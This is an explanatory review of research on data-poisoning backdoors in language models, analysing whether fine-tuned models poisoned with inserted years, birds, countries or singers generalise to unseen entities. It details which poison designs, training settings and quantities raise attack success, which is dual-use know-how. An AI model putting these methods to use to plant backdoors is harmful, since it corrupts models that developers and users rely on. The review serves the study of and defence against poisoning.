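# Do poisoned language models learn a category or memorise examples? How data-poisoning backdoors generalise to unseen entities

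## What it means for a poisoned model to learn a category

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds a few crafted examples to a dataset so that a machine-learning model someone else trains on it behaves in some respect as the attacker wants. The attacker may want a language model to give a false classification, produce nonsense, or include a particular word in its text. For *PoisonForge*, a benchmark for attacks that plant words in this way, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) mixed ten poisoned examples into a thousand ordinary ones. Each poisoned example answered a request for a poem with a given title, and each answer mentioned a year. The ten answers contained seven different years, including 1987, 1998 and 2004. Twelve models trained on such a mixture were then given 500 new titles. Each model wrote 39 different years on average, 32 of which appeared in none of the poisoned examples.

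The most natural interpretation is that the models learned a rule, something like "put a year in the poem", rather than a list of seven years. Someone who finds the poisoned examples knows what to look for in the outputs if the model only repeats those examples, but if it has learned the category, the examples include only a fraction of what it may write.

### The vocabulary of a poisoning attack

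A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict text from the web and other large collections. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage that adapts the model to some use, usually by training it on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Sun and colleagues point out that practitioners often take these pairs from public repositories or outside vendors, which gives an attacker a chance to insert poisoned examples.

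Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the model. To reduce the computing resources needed, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds a matrix B with 4,096 rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and 4,096 columns, and the model computes with W plus a multiple of the product BA. When r is 64, the value Sun and colleagues chose, training changes only about 524,000 numbers for that matrix.

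A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. The condition in the input is the trigger, and the output it produces is the payload. Early backdoors in language models used rare strings as triggers. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cf", which hardly anyone would type by chance in the middle of a sentence. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) calls such triggers syntactic because they depend on the surface of the text. It calls triggers semantic if they depend on meaning, so that any input on the attacker's chosen topic activates the backdoor.

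A whole task can also be the condition. In the poem experiment, the request contains no code word. The model includes a year when the user asks for a poem and behaves as before on other tasks. Sun and colleagues distinguish this from a conventional backdoor, calling it trigger-free and a form of targeted poisoning in which the definition of the task determines whether the poisoned content appears. Fendley and colleagues instead use "identity trigger" for attacks in which the attacker changes nothing in the input, while *Lethe* (2025) uses "triggerless" for attacks set off by a topic, a meaning or a sentence structure. The disagreement is mostly about terminology. If "trigger" means any condition that the model has learned to respond to, then a phrase, a topic and a task are all triggers, and one can ask how broadly each one applies.

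Two rates measure how well such an attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted test cases in which the payload appears, and the spillover rate is the share of non-targeted test cases in which it appears. Ideally for the attacker, the ASR is close to 100% and the spillover rate is close to zero. Sun and colleagues tested each poisoned model on 500 new instances of the target task and 500 instances from 50 other tasks not used in training. They searched the outputs for any entry on a fixed list, the lexicon. When the category was years, the lexicon covered 1970 to 2025.

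Neither number measures whether the model has learned a category. A model that put 1998 into every poem would reach an ASR of 100%, and so would a model that used all 56 years in the lexicon. The definition of ASR also depends on the attack. When the payload is a false label, ASR is the share of test inputs that a classifier mislabels as the attacker intended, so ASRs of 50% in two papers may not be comparable.

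### What the model writes and what sets it off

A backdoor can generalise in its payload, so that the model writes entities absent from the poisoned data, or in its trigger, so that inputs absent from that data activate the backdoor. It is easy to mistake evidence about one kind of generalisation for evidence about the other.

In the poem experiment, the trigger was always a request for a poem, but the payload varied, with the years in the output spreading well beyond those in the poison. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports a case where the range of triggers widened. A model trained with the single trigger "James Bond" also produced the attack in response to "Jim Bond" and "James Bind", though less often. This result doesn't depend on any variation in the model's response.

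Triggers and payloads also need different tests. To test a trigger, an evaluator can put any string in the input and measure the ASR. An unseen payload is harder to test, because the evaluator has to collect outputs and see whether the entity appears, or compute the probability that the model assigns to it. If a certain year never appears in 500 poems, the model may be unable to produce it as a payload, or it may produce it once in a thousand poems. A failure to respond to a chosen trigger is better evidence, because the string was in the input.

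Fendley and colleagues classify both triggers and payloads as "concrete" or "meta". A concrete trigger or payload is a fixed operation on text, such as inserting one word, while a meta one is defined only by a concept, such as the presence of an insult somewhere in the output. This scheme is useful for describing what an attacker planned, but what the model learned can differ. The "James Bond" trigger was fully concrete, yet the model also reacted to its neighbours. An attacker may also plan for a category and get a model that mostly repeats the few members in the poisoned data, as happened with pop singers in the experiments of Sun and colleagues.

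### Memorised examples, spelling patterns and categories

Suppose an attacker's poisoned examples mention eagles, parrots and swans. The model could have learned at least three things from them. Under instance memorisation, it reproduces or reacts to only those birds. Under a token-pattern rule, it generalises to strings that share a token (one of the word pieces a model splits text into) or some other surface form with the poisoned ones. Under a category rule, it generalises to other birds, whatever their names look like. The table gives the predictions, where "yes" means that the model writes the entity in payload tests or reacts to it in trigger tests.

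| Hypothesis | Seen entity ("eagle") | Unseen member, similar spelling ("golden eagle") | Unseen member, different spelling ("heron") | Non-member ("eagle ray", "salmon") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance memorisation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Token-pattern rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for "eagle ray", no for "salmon" |
| Category rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Seen entities cannot distinguish the hypotheses, since all of them predict the same result. A response to "golden eagle" rules out only pure memorisation. A response to "heron" is the strongest evidence that the model has learned the category, because a heron is a bird but its name doesn't contain "eagle". An eagle ray is a fish, so a model that responds to "eagle ray" has probably learned to respond to the word "eagle".

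Years are a worse test than birds in this respect because every year from 1970 to 2025 has four digits and begins with 19 or 20, so an unseen year nearly always resembles a seen one. The 32 new years in the poems are therefore evidence against instance memorisation, but they fit a token-pattern rule about as well as a category rule.

The same difficulty arises in research on how learners classify objects. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) considers a learner that has to decide from colour and shape whether a new object is a "dax", an invented label. If the object has the colour of a known dax and a shape the learner has never seen, a learner with the rule that colour decides the label will answer "dax". A learner that has no rule and compares the object with examples it has met will give the same answer, so an observer cannot tell which method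 the learner used. The answers differ once the training examples include evidence that shape does not predict the label. The rule learner still answers "dax", but the comparing learner favours neither label, because the new object resembles examples of both. Whether a test can distinguish the two learners thus depends on the training examples as much as on the test item.

The hypotheses can be hard to tell apart. A model that compares new names with memorised ones by meaning would also respond to herons, much as a model with a category rule would. Any difference should appear at the edges of the category. A response based on similarity should be weaker for atypical birds such as penguins, and might extend to bats, whereas a rule should include penguins and exclude bats. A single model may also behave differently with calendar years than with people's names, or generalise its payload but not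 its trigger. It is hard to predict what a model will learn. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) began with the hypothesis that a model would learn a structural rule for its trigger, but reports a narrower result.

### Earlier work on phrases, tasks and numbers of examples

Researchers knew well before the poem experiment that a few examples can plant a backdoor. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned phrases of their choice, such as "James Bond: No Time to Die", into triggers. They fine-tuned a sentiment classifier on 67,439 ordinary examples and up to 50 poisoned ones, then tested it on 100 negative sentences into which they had inserted the phrase. With 50 poisoned examples that contained the phrase, the classifier labelled all 100 sentences positive. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1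 percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues also built poisoned examples that shared no token with the phrase, such as "J flows brilliant is great", and 50 of these still succeeded on 49% of the test sentences about James Bond. They started from sentences that contained the phrase and replaced tokens one by one until none of the phrase's tokens remained. At each step they estimated how training on the altered sentence would change the model's answers on inputs with the phrase. The model therefore reacted to a phrase that the poison never contained, but this is not generalisation to an unseen entity, because the examples were designed to target that phrase. Every test sentence also contained it, so the 49% does not show whether the classifier had also started to label other films positive.

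*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) applied the attack to models that follow instructions across many tasks, and tested whether poisoning some tasks affects others. The researchers put poisoned examples into five of ten training datasets and tested on thirteen classification tasks left out of training. With 100 examples of negative text about James Bond labelled positive, the misclassification rate on negative test inputs that mentioned him was 92.8%. With 100 correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would be less likely to notice, it was 55.6%.

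Wan and colleagues also tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger phrase appeared. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and found that the attack did more damage on held-out tasks when those examples were spread over more tasks. With poison in only two tasks, the phrase lowered held-out scores by 10.6 points, slightly more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost. With poison in 36 tasks, it lowered them by 42.9 to 46.0 points.

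Generalisation across tasks does not show that a backdoor will also generalise across entities. A variety of birds in the poison may make a backdoor spread to all birds, but these tests did not check for that, because they used the same phrase as the poison. When Wan and colleagues tried other phrases, such as "Apple iPhone", they poisoned for each phrase and tested on that phrase. A backdoor that makes a model treat any mention of James Bond as praise, in thirteen tasks it never trained on, may have no effect on mentions of Sherlock Holmes.

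The number of examples an attack needs is a separate question. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to a thousand characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. With 100 documents the attack failed. The result is important because earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

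Souly and colleagues' experiment with a noise payload does not directly test whether models learn categories, because a single constant string triggered the behaviour. Their other experiments, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests, come closer. In these they measured "near-trigger accuracy", which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a similar-looking but wrong trigger. A high value means that the trigger has hardly generalised, even to lookalikes. The value stayed high after fine-tuning. In some of the pretraining runs it dropped somewhat right after the poisoning, then recovered as training continued on clean data. These models learned a narrow backdoor from few examples.

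## An experiment with inserted years, birds, countries and singers

In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poison repeated one trigger string and produced narrow backdoors. *PoisonForge* is more useful for studying categories because it compares two kinds of poison under similar conditions. Every poisoned response contained the same word or name in fixed mode, while in category mode each contained a member of a category, which could vary between responses.

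### The models, the data and the poison

The twelve models have publicly available weights and between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. They come from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Each training run used a thousand ordinary examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, and ten poisoned examples, all from a single target task. The target task was to write a poem from a title, to expand a short summary of an event into a longer story, or to write a story around a list of given facts.

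None of the ordinary examples came from the target task, so in the poem runs every poem in the fine-tuning data contained the payload. This makes the attack easier than it might be in practice. If a dataset already held a few hundred clean poems, the model would also learn to write poems without years, and the experiment did not test how much that would weaken the attack. Clean data on other subjects may matter less, since the amount of clean data hardly affected the backdoor's success in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues.

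To make the poisoned examples, Sun and colleagues had one language model write responses that included the chosen word, while another rated how natural they sounded. They asked for either one or five mentions in each response. In category mode, all five mentions were of the same member, so one poem might mention 1998 five times and the next might mention 2004 five times. They also asked for responses of different lengths, roughly 100, 500 or 1,000 words. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for medium-length poems and for models trained with LoRA.

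The table gives the average success rates of the twelve models when each poisoned response had five mentions.

| Category | Lexicon for category mode | ASR, category mode | Word for fixed mode | ASR, fixed mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | The 56 years from 1970 to 2025 | 77.9% | 1997 | 64.5% |
| Countries | The 7 countries of Central America | 59.4% | Guatemala | About 51–59% |
| Birds | 22 bird species | 51.4% | birds | About 57–65% |
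| Singers | At least 80 male pop singers | 12.7% | Michael Jackson | 50.4% |

The two ranges follow from other figures in *PoisonForge*. Fixed-mode success averaged 57.7% over the four categories and was highest for years and lowest for singers. For countries, the success rate was higher in category mode than in fixed mode.

### Why the better mode depends on the category

The fixed-mode rates are fairly similar, but the category-mode rates range from 12.7% to 77.9%. The most successful single run was also in category mode, with Qwen-3-8B writing a year in 91.5% of its poems. The models included Michael Jackson about half the time, so the low rate for singers cannot be due to singers being hard to fit into a poem. Sun and colleagues suggest that years and countries form small sets with clear boundaries, whereas singers' names are so numerous and varied that ten examples do not convey the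 category.

They also compared the modes across all three tasks, using Spearman's rank correlation on 864 runs, 216 for each category. A positive correlation means that category-mode runs tended to rank above fixed-mode runs in success, and a negative one means the reverse. The correlation was +0.40 for years, -0.45 for birds and -0.25 for singers. For countries it was -0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers pooled the four categories, the positive and negative values nearly cancelled out, leaving -0.06. The choice of mode matters a good deal for three of the four categories, but this can't be seen from the pooled figure alone.

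However, the comparison was probably unbalanced. The number of runs fits four combinations of mode and mentions at medium length, plus short and long responses in fixed mode with one mention. If so, half of the category-mode runs had five mentions, but only a quarter of the fixed-mode runs did. On the poem task, the medium-length runs average about 42% in fixed mode and 36% in category mode. Including the short and long runs lowers the fixed-mode average to about 32%. The imbalance therefore favours category mode, so +0.40 is probably somewhat too high for years, and the values for birds and singers would probably be more negative in a balanced comparison.

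A rank correlation also measures how consistently one mode beats the other, not by how much. On poems with five mentions, singers did almost 38 points worse in category mode than in fixed mode, while birds did 5 to 13 points worse. Yet the correlation is weaker for singers, probably because they rarely appeared in either mode on the harder tasks, so chance had more influence on the ranking.

The comparison for birds has its own flaw, because the two modes did not plant the same kind of word. The fixed word was "birds", but the lexicon for category mode listed species. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), a follow-up on finding such poisoning, also reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the word "birds" in verse without any poisoning. Some of the successes in fixed mode may therefore be ordinary poems about birds rather than effects of the poisoning.

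The fixed words also differ in how common they are. Sun and colleagues estimated that "birds" occurs 147 million times in a large collection of web text and "1997" 114 million times, compared with 7 million for "Guatemala" and 6 million for "Michael Jackson". Success in fixed mode tended to be higher for the more common words, but four words are too few to separate the effect of frequency from that of other differences between them.

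### What raises or lowers the success rate

Attacks were much more successful when each poisoned response contained five mentions instead of one. Average success rose from 26.0% to 57.7% in fixed mode and from 21.1% to 50.4% in category mode. A count of ten poisoned examples therefore understates the model's exposure in the stronger attacks, since ten responses with five mentions each contain the payload fifty times.

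Longer responses made the attack less effective. In fixed mode with one mention, average success fell from 33.7% for short poems to 26.0% for medium ones and 11.4% for long ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because a single word makes up a smaller part of a long response. To test the idea, they trained Qwen-2-7B on long poems that always had the word in the first fifth of the text. Success rose from 13.2% to 45.6% for 1997 and from 15.4% to 55.6% for Guatemala. It also rose, to 32.2% and 43.8%, when the word was always in the last fifth. The poems in all these tests were equally long and mentioned the word equally often, so the word's predictable position may have caused the increases.

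The training method made an even bigger difference. In a test on three of the models, the average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and only 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues again suggest dilution: full fine-tuning spreads its changes over all the weights, while LoRA concentrates them in a small part of the possible changes, where the poison has relatively more influence. However, they also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, ten times lower for full fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method.

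The follow-up suggests that the learning rate matters. For *Localize-and-Detect*, the researchers fully fine-tuned 72 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with names as the payload, varying the learning rate, the task, the mode and the number of poisoned examples. Sixteen of the models wrote the payload in at least 60% of responses, and all sixteen had the higher learning rate. Among 54 more models with birds, countries or years as the payload, 22 reached 60%. Full fine-tuning clearly does not protect a model by itself, and the 4.7% is better read as the result for one set of training choices.

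Other research points in the opposite direction. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that LoRA made a model harder to backdoor than full fine-tuning did. They mainly used BERT-large, an older model for classifying text, and poisoned it with examples that paired a fixed string with a false label. On some datasets, LoRA was up to 30% better at resisting the backdoor. They argue that LoRA can change the model in fewer ways, which makes the model less able to treat an input with the trigger differently from the same input without it. They also found that resistance fell as the rank increased, and their default rank was 8, while Sun and colleagues used 64. The attacks are different enough that both results could be correct, but together they don't show which method is safer in general.

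Success also depended on which tokens counted towards the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next token, which training tries to reduce. Sun and colleagues normally computed the loss only on the responses. When they included the instructions as well, average success in three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. They attribute the drop to the instructions taking up part of the training signal while containing none of the payload. The size of the drop varied widely between models. Gemma-2-9B went from 33.5% to 26.3%, whereas Qwen-2-7B went from 37.1% to 4.4%, with no successes in 7 of its 16 configurations. The comparison with full fine-tuning used the same three models, but their average with LoRA was 43.1% there and 38.6% here, so the 4.7% from that comparison and the 17.7% here are not directly comparable.

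### The size of the model and the task

Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its vulnerability. After they controlled for the other variables, the correlation between size and success was +0.05, which is not statistically significant. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues got a different result in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). They fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on data with up to 2% harmful examples, and concluded that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster, with the Gemma-2 family as a probable exception.

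The two studies may disagree less than it seems. Bowen and colleagues chose model series that each contain several sizes, while the correlation in *PoisonForge* is across families that differ in many other ways. Within families, average success on poems mostly increases with size. It rises from 33.7% for Qwen-3-4B to 46.5% for Qwen-3-8B, and from 41.6% to 43.8% between the two Llama models. The rates for the four Qwen-2 models, from smallest to largest, are 30.1%, 37.1%, 52.2% and 47.6%. Gemma-2 is again the exception, with 38.4% for the 2B model and 35.8% for the 9B model. Some of these differences are small and most come from a single run per configuration, so they are only weak evidence of an effect of size.

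The target task mattered more than the size of the model. Averaged over both modes and all four categories, the success rate was 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for stories expanded from a summary and 12.3% for stories based on facts. This is probably because a poem title has about three words and leaves the model free to write about almost anything, while a list of facts determines much of the story. Input length only roughly predicts success, though, since a fourth task, writing dialogue, had the longest inputs but a success rate of 17.1%.

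These differences make it hard to predict how well an attack will work on a new task. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the poem results to predict whether success would be high, medium or low from the design of the poison. It was right for 71.2% of the runs on models left out of its training, but for only 47.9% and 37.8% of the runs on the two story tasks, where it overestimated success. When they added average input length as a predictor and trained the classifier on two tasks to predict the third, accuracy on the story tasks rose to 74.7% and 82.6%.

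How the two modes compare also depends on the task. When models expanded summaries of events, category mode with five mentions reached 82.3% for years and fixed mode 23.2%. Stories about events often include dates, and the researchers did not report how often unpoisoned models write a year on this task, so the gap may not mean that the models learned the category much more easily than the single year.

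### Twenty examples instead of ten

Category mode may have worked poorly for singers because ten examples were too few. Sun and colleagues tried twenty, but only with Qwen-2-7B and only on the fact-based stories. In category mode with five mentions, the success rate rose from 2.0% to 16.8% for singers and from 5.0% to 21.4% for countries.

This does not show that the model had begun to learn the categories, because additional examples seem to have strengthened the attack in general. In fixed mode, where there is no category to learn, success with Michael Jackson rose even more, from 4.8% to 28.6%. The results are also noisy. For Guatemala with one mention, success fell from 19.6% to 9.0% when the number of examples doubled, which the researchers think may be due to the particular examples they drew. They did not repeat the test with years or birds. They also do not report how many different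 singers the model named after twenty examples, so it may just have repeated the names in the poisoned data more often.

*Localize-and-Detect* used 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples, but its experiments do not settle whether models learn a category or memorise examples. Of 36 Llama models trained in category mode, 15 wrote the payload in at least 60% of responses. This score included only category members that occurred in the poisoned examples, so writing unseen singers would not have raised it.

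### Spillover and repeated runs

The poisoned models rarely wrote the payload outside the target task. Sun and colleagues report a mean spillover rate of 0.47%, and the highest rate in any configuration was 6.6%. Before fine-tuning, the models never wrote the payload on the 50 non-target tasks. The poisoned models also kept their general abilities. Their scores on three standard benchmarks differed from those of the original models by an average of 1.0 percentage point.

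An average over 50 tasks can hide a leak into one or two of them. If a model put a year into every response on one task and into no response on the other 49, its spillover rate would be only 2%. *Localize-and-Detect* reports leaks into individual tasks. Of its 108 poisoned Llama models, some trained on as many as 50 poisoned examples, 23 wrote the payload in at least 60% of responses on some task other than the target. One wrote "1997" on a different story-writing task. Some models therefore learned a broader condition than the task in the poison.

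Most of the results in *PoisonForge* come from one random selection of data. The researchers repeated the poem experiment with two other selections on three models. Averaged over the four categories, the standard deviation between selections was below 7 percentage points. In category mode, years always did best and singers worst. The sampling method also made little difference, with success at 38.9% when the models picked tokens partly at random and 38.4% when they always picked the most likely one.

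Individual categories were less stable. For countries in category mode, the success rate of Qwen-2-7B averaged 57.0% with a standard deviation of 16.0 points. All twelve models seem to have trained on the same ten examples for a given configuration, so averaging over the models does not remove the error due to the choice of examples. A different set could put birds (51.4%) ahead of countries (59.4%), but it is very unlikely to close the 65-point gap between years and singers.

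### What the success rates leave open

The ASR counts seen and unseen members of a category alike, so the 77.9% for years does not show whether the models generalised beyond the seven years in the poison.

Comparing the two modes gives some indirect evidence that the models learned something the years have in common. In fixed mode, all ten examples teach the model to write 1997, whereas in category mode each of the seven years appears in only one or two examples. If the models memorised every year separately, category mode should be less successful, but it was more successful by 13 points. This suggests that examples with different years reinforced one another. The evidence is weak because success is also easier in category mode, where a poem that happens to mention 2003 counts as a success rather than a failure.

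For singers, category mode was much less successful than fixed mode. This would be expected if the models memorised the names separately, since each name had fewer examples. It would also be expected if they learned little of any kind from this poison, as the 12.7% rate suggests, since most poems contained no singer from the lexicon.

The success rate can be misleading. *Localize-and-Detect* trained one model in category mode on ten pieces of verse that mentioned Central American countries. The model then wrote a country from the poison in 52% of its responses, and "Costa Rica" alone appeared in 52%. A single memorised country can therefore produce a success rate close to the average for countries across the twelve models.

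## Counting unseen entities in the generated text

One way to test whether a poisoned model only repeats its examples is to compare the entities in its outputs with those in the poison. Sun and colleagues did this with the 500 poems that each of the twelve models wrote after training in category mode with five mentions. An entity from the lexicon counted as novel if it appeared in a model's poems but in none of the ten poisoned poems. The novelty rate is the share of distinct entities in the outputs that are novel. The table gives averages over the twelve models.

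| Category | Members in the lexicon | Distinct members in the poison | Distinct members in the outputs | Novel members | Novelty rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 56 | 7 | 39 | 32 | 82% |
| Birds | 22 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| Countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 52% |
| Singers | 86 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 53% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models learned a rule when the entities were years, but mostly reproduced the singers they had seen. The years the models wrote most often, such as 2008, 2003 and 2013, were nearly all absent from the poisoned data. The most frequent singers were Bruno Mars and Shawn Mendes, both in the poisoned data, while unseen singers such as Drake and Michael Jackson appeared only occasionally. The researchers place birds and countries between these two cases.

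### Similar novelty rates with different meanings

The novelty rate alone cannot support this ranking, because countries and singers score almost the same. Singers score one point higher, although Sun and colleagues describe them as the clearest case of reproduction.

Part of the problem is that the highest possible rate differs between categories. Two of the seven countries were in the poison, so a model that wrote all seven would have a novelty rate of only 71.4%, while one that wrote all 86 singers would have a rate of 96.5%. A model that draws members evenly from the lexicon should also have these rates, however many poems it writes. The expected rates for years and birds are 87.5% and 86.4%. The observed rates are 94% of the expected value for years, 87% for birds, 73% for countries and 55% for singers. This order fits the researchers' description much better.

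The novelty rate also depends on how many different members the poison contained. In every row of the table, the number of distinct members minus the number of novel members equals the number in the poison, so the models seem to have written nearly all the members they had seen. If the poison had contained seven singers instead of three, and the models had written all seven plus the same four unseen ones, the novelty rate would have fallen from 57% to 36% even though the number of new names stayed the same.

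The 57% is the ratio of the averages, four novel singers out of seven, whereas the table gives 53%. For countries, the averages are three out of five, or 60%, and the table gives 52%. Both figures can be correct, because an average of rates is not the same as a ratio of averages. For example, if one model writes three countries, one of them novel, and another writes seven, five of them novel, their rates of 33% and 71% average 52%, but six of their ten countries are novel, which is 60%. Sun and colleagues report a range of three to seven countries per model, so differences of this kind could explain the gap.

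The description of the singers has a more serious inconsistency. Sun and colleagues write that many models had a novelty rate of 0%, which would be strong evidence of memorisation. They also write that each model produced between four and nine distinct names. The poison contained only three names, so every model must have produced at least one new name, giving it a novelty rate of at least 25%. The average of 53% fits the range of four to nine names. If four of the twelve models had a rate of zero, the other eight would need to average about 80%, which is impossible with at most nine names if those include all three from the poison. The zeros may come from other runs, such as those on the two story tasks, but they only weakly support a claim about these poems. The stronger evidence for memorisation is that the most frequent names came from the poison.

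### Coverage and the number of successful poems

Another measure of generalisation is the coverage of unseen members, which is the share of the unseen part of the lexicon that a model uses. It clearly separates singers from the other categories. The next table gives this coverage and a correction for the number of poems that contained any member. The observed numbers come from *PoisonForge*, and the other figures are calculated from its published averages.

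| Category | Coverage of unseen members | Successful poems per model | Distinct members expected from even drawing | Distinct members observed | Observed as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 32 of 49 (65%) | About 390 | 56 | 39 | 70% |
| Birds | 9 of 19 (47%) | About 257 | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| Countries | 3 of 5 (60%) | About 297 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| Singers | 4 of 83 (5%) | About 64 | 45 | 7 | 15% |

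The correction is necessary because the attack on singers rarely succeeded. Multiplying the success rate by 500 gives about 64 successful poems for singers. Even if each poem contained a different singer's name, 22 of the 86 names would be missing. Comparing the uncorrected coverage for singers with that for years would therefore be unfair, because about 390 poems could have included a new member of the years category.

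If each successful poem contained one member, drawn uniformly at random from a lexicon of L, a particular member would be missing from one poem with probability 1 − 1/L and from all n poems with probability (1 − 1/L)^n. The expected number of distinct members is therefore L(1 − (1 − 1/L)^n). For singers, L is 86 and n is 64, which gives about 45 distinct names, about 44 of them unseen. The models wrote four unseen names. The small number of successful poems explains some of the low coverage, but most of the gap remains.

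Research on the diversity of text has used the same formula. A common measure, the Distinct score, divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. It tends to fall as texts get longer, because many of the added words have already appeared. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) proposed dividing instead by the number of different words expected if every word were equally likely to be drawn. They tested both scores on ten methods for generating dialogue. With the corrected score, the rank correlation with human ratings of diversity rose from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on another. Liu and colleagues found that the corrected score still fell for longer texts in some data, such as Twitter posts, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes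 it as independent of length.

Other plausible assumptions would leave the expected number of singers about the same or raise it. *PoisonForge* gives the size of the singer lexicon as 86 in one place and 80 in another, but the expected number is still about 44 with 80 names. If each successful poem named two different singers, the expected number would rise to about 67, which would widen the gap. The researchers ran each model three times to measure success, and if they also pooled those runs when counting names, drawing names evenly would give about 77.

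Using averages over the models biases the estimate upwards, because each additional successful poem adds fewer new names than the one before. A model with many successes therefore does not fully make up for a model with few. If half the models had 10 successful poems and half had 118, the average would still be 64 poems, but the expected number of distinct names would fall from 45 to 37. Only an extreme imbalance could bring it near seven, since the average would be about 14 names even if two of the twelve models had produced all the successes.

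Ecologists face a similar problem when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. One solution, called rarefaction, is to estimate how many species a smaller sample would contain. If the models used their 39 years evenly, a sample of 64 successful poems would contain about 32 of the years, or fewer if some years were much more common than others. If they also used the 12 birds and the five countries evenly, the sample would include almost all of them.

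The formula can also be solved for the number of equally common species that would produce the observed count, as *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients* explains. For singers, that number is about seven. A model that used twenty singers equally often would be expected to name 19 of them in 64 poems, so the sample was large enough to reveal a much wider repertoire if the models had used one evenly.

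### Language models rarely choose evenly

However, Liu and colleagues treat drawing evenly as an upper bound on diversity, and language models usually fall far below it when they have a free choice. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories and, in a separate prompt, to pick a word. Most of the models answered each prompt eight times. When asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time. Countries were among the least concentrated categories, with the most common answer making up 31% of responses.

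Parikh also compared the models with people on 14 categories, counting only each model's most frequent answer. The models' choices were about as diverse as 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for the people. The comparison is approximate because the models and the people followed different procedures.

Language models do not sample evenly even when instructed to. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, prompted GPT-4o 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100, and it returned 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of cases. Models from five other families also returned some numbers disproportionately often, although not always the same ones.

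A model could therefore learn the rule "insert a year" perfectly and still leave many years unused, so the 17 years that the average model never wrote do not show that its rule excluded them. The 39 years it did write are impressive for a system that tends to repeat itself. The comparison with Parikh and Jang and colleagues isn't quite fair, because they repeated the same prompts, whereas every poem had a different title, which could lead the model to a different year. Jang and colleagues found that rewording a survey question and reordering its options made a model's answers more varied.

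This tendency also makes it harder to conclude that the models memorised the singers' names. A model with the rule "mention a male pop singer" might repeatedly choose the same few names. The most frequent names came from the poison, which suggests memorisation, but GPT-4o chose those names when it wrote the poisoned poems. If language models share favourites among singers as they do among trees, the twelve models might have favoured Bruno Mars and Shawn Mendes anyway. Asking the unpoisoned models to name a male pop singer would be a simple way to check, but Sun and colleagues do not report doing so.

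### How often each entity appears

The novelty rate and the coverage both ignore how often a model writes about each entity, so one poem about Drake counts as much as a hundred about Bruno Mars. As a result, a model that had memorised three names and very occasionally wrote another would look more and more creative as the researchers collected more poems.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two models each write 70 poems that name a singer, using three seen names and four unseen ones. The first uses each seen name in 22 poems and each unseen name in one. The second uses all seven names in ten poems each. Both have a novelty rate of 57% and the same coverage, but unseen names appear in only 6% of the first model's successful poems, compared with 57% of the second's.

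The published averages are consistent with almost any share of the successful poems containing unseen entities. If each successful poem contains one entity, the 32 unseen years must appear in at least 32 of the 390 poems, or 8%. If each of the seven seen years appeared only once, unseen years would account for the other 383, or 98%. The possible range is 6% to 95% for singers and 1% to 99% for countries. The 60% coverage for countries could therefore come from just three poems out of almost 300, with the rest repeating the two countries in the poison.

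The details Sun and colleagues report about the most frequent entities narrow the range for years. If the three most common years were all unseen, as their examples suggest, then at least 35% of the successful poems contained an unseen year. The true share is probably higher, since this minimum assumes that all seven seen years were as common as the top three and that the other unseen years appeared only once each. This is quite strong evidence that the models did more than repeat the poisoned examples.

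For singers, the same approach is less informative. Even if the two most common names came from the poison, the four unseen names could together account for about two-thirds of the successful poems if each was as common as those two. The claim that the models mostly reproduced names therefore depends on the researchers' remark that unseen names appeared only occasionally, and they give no counts.

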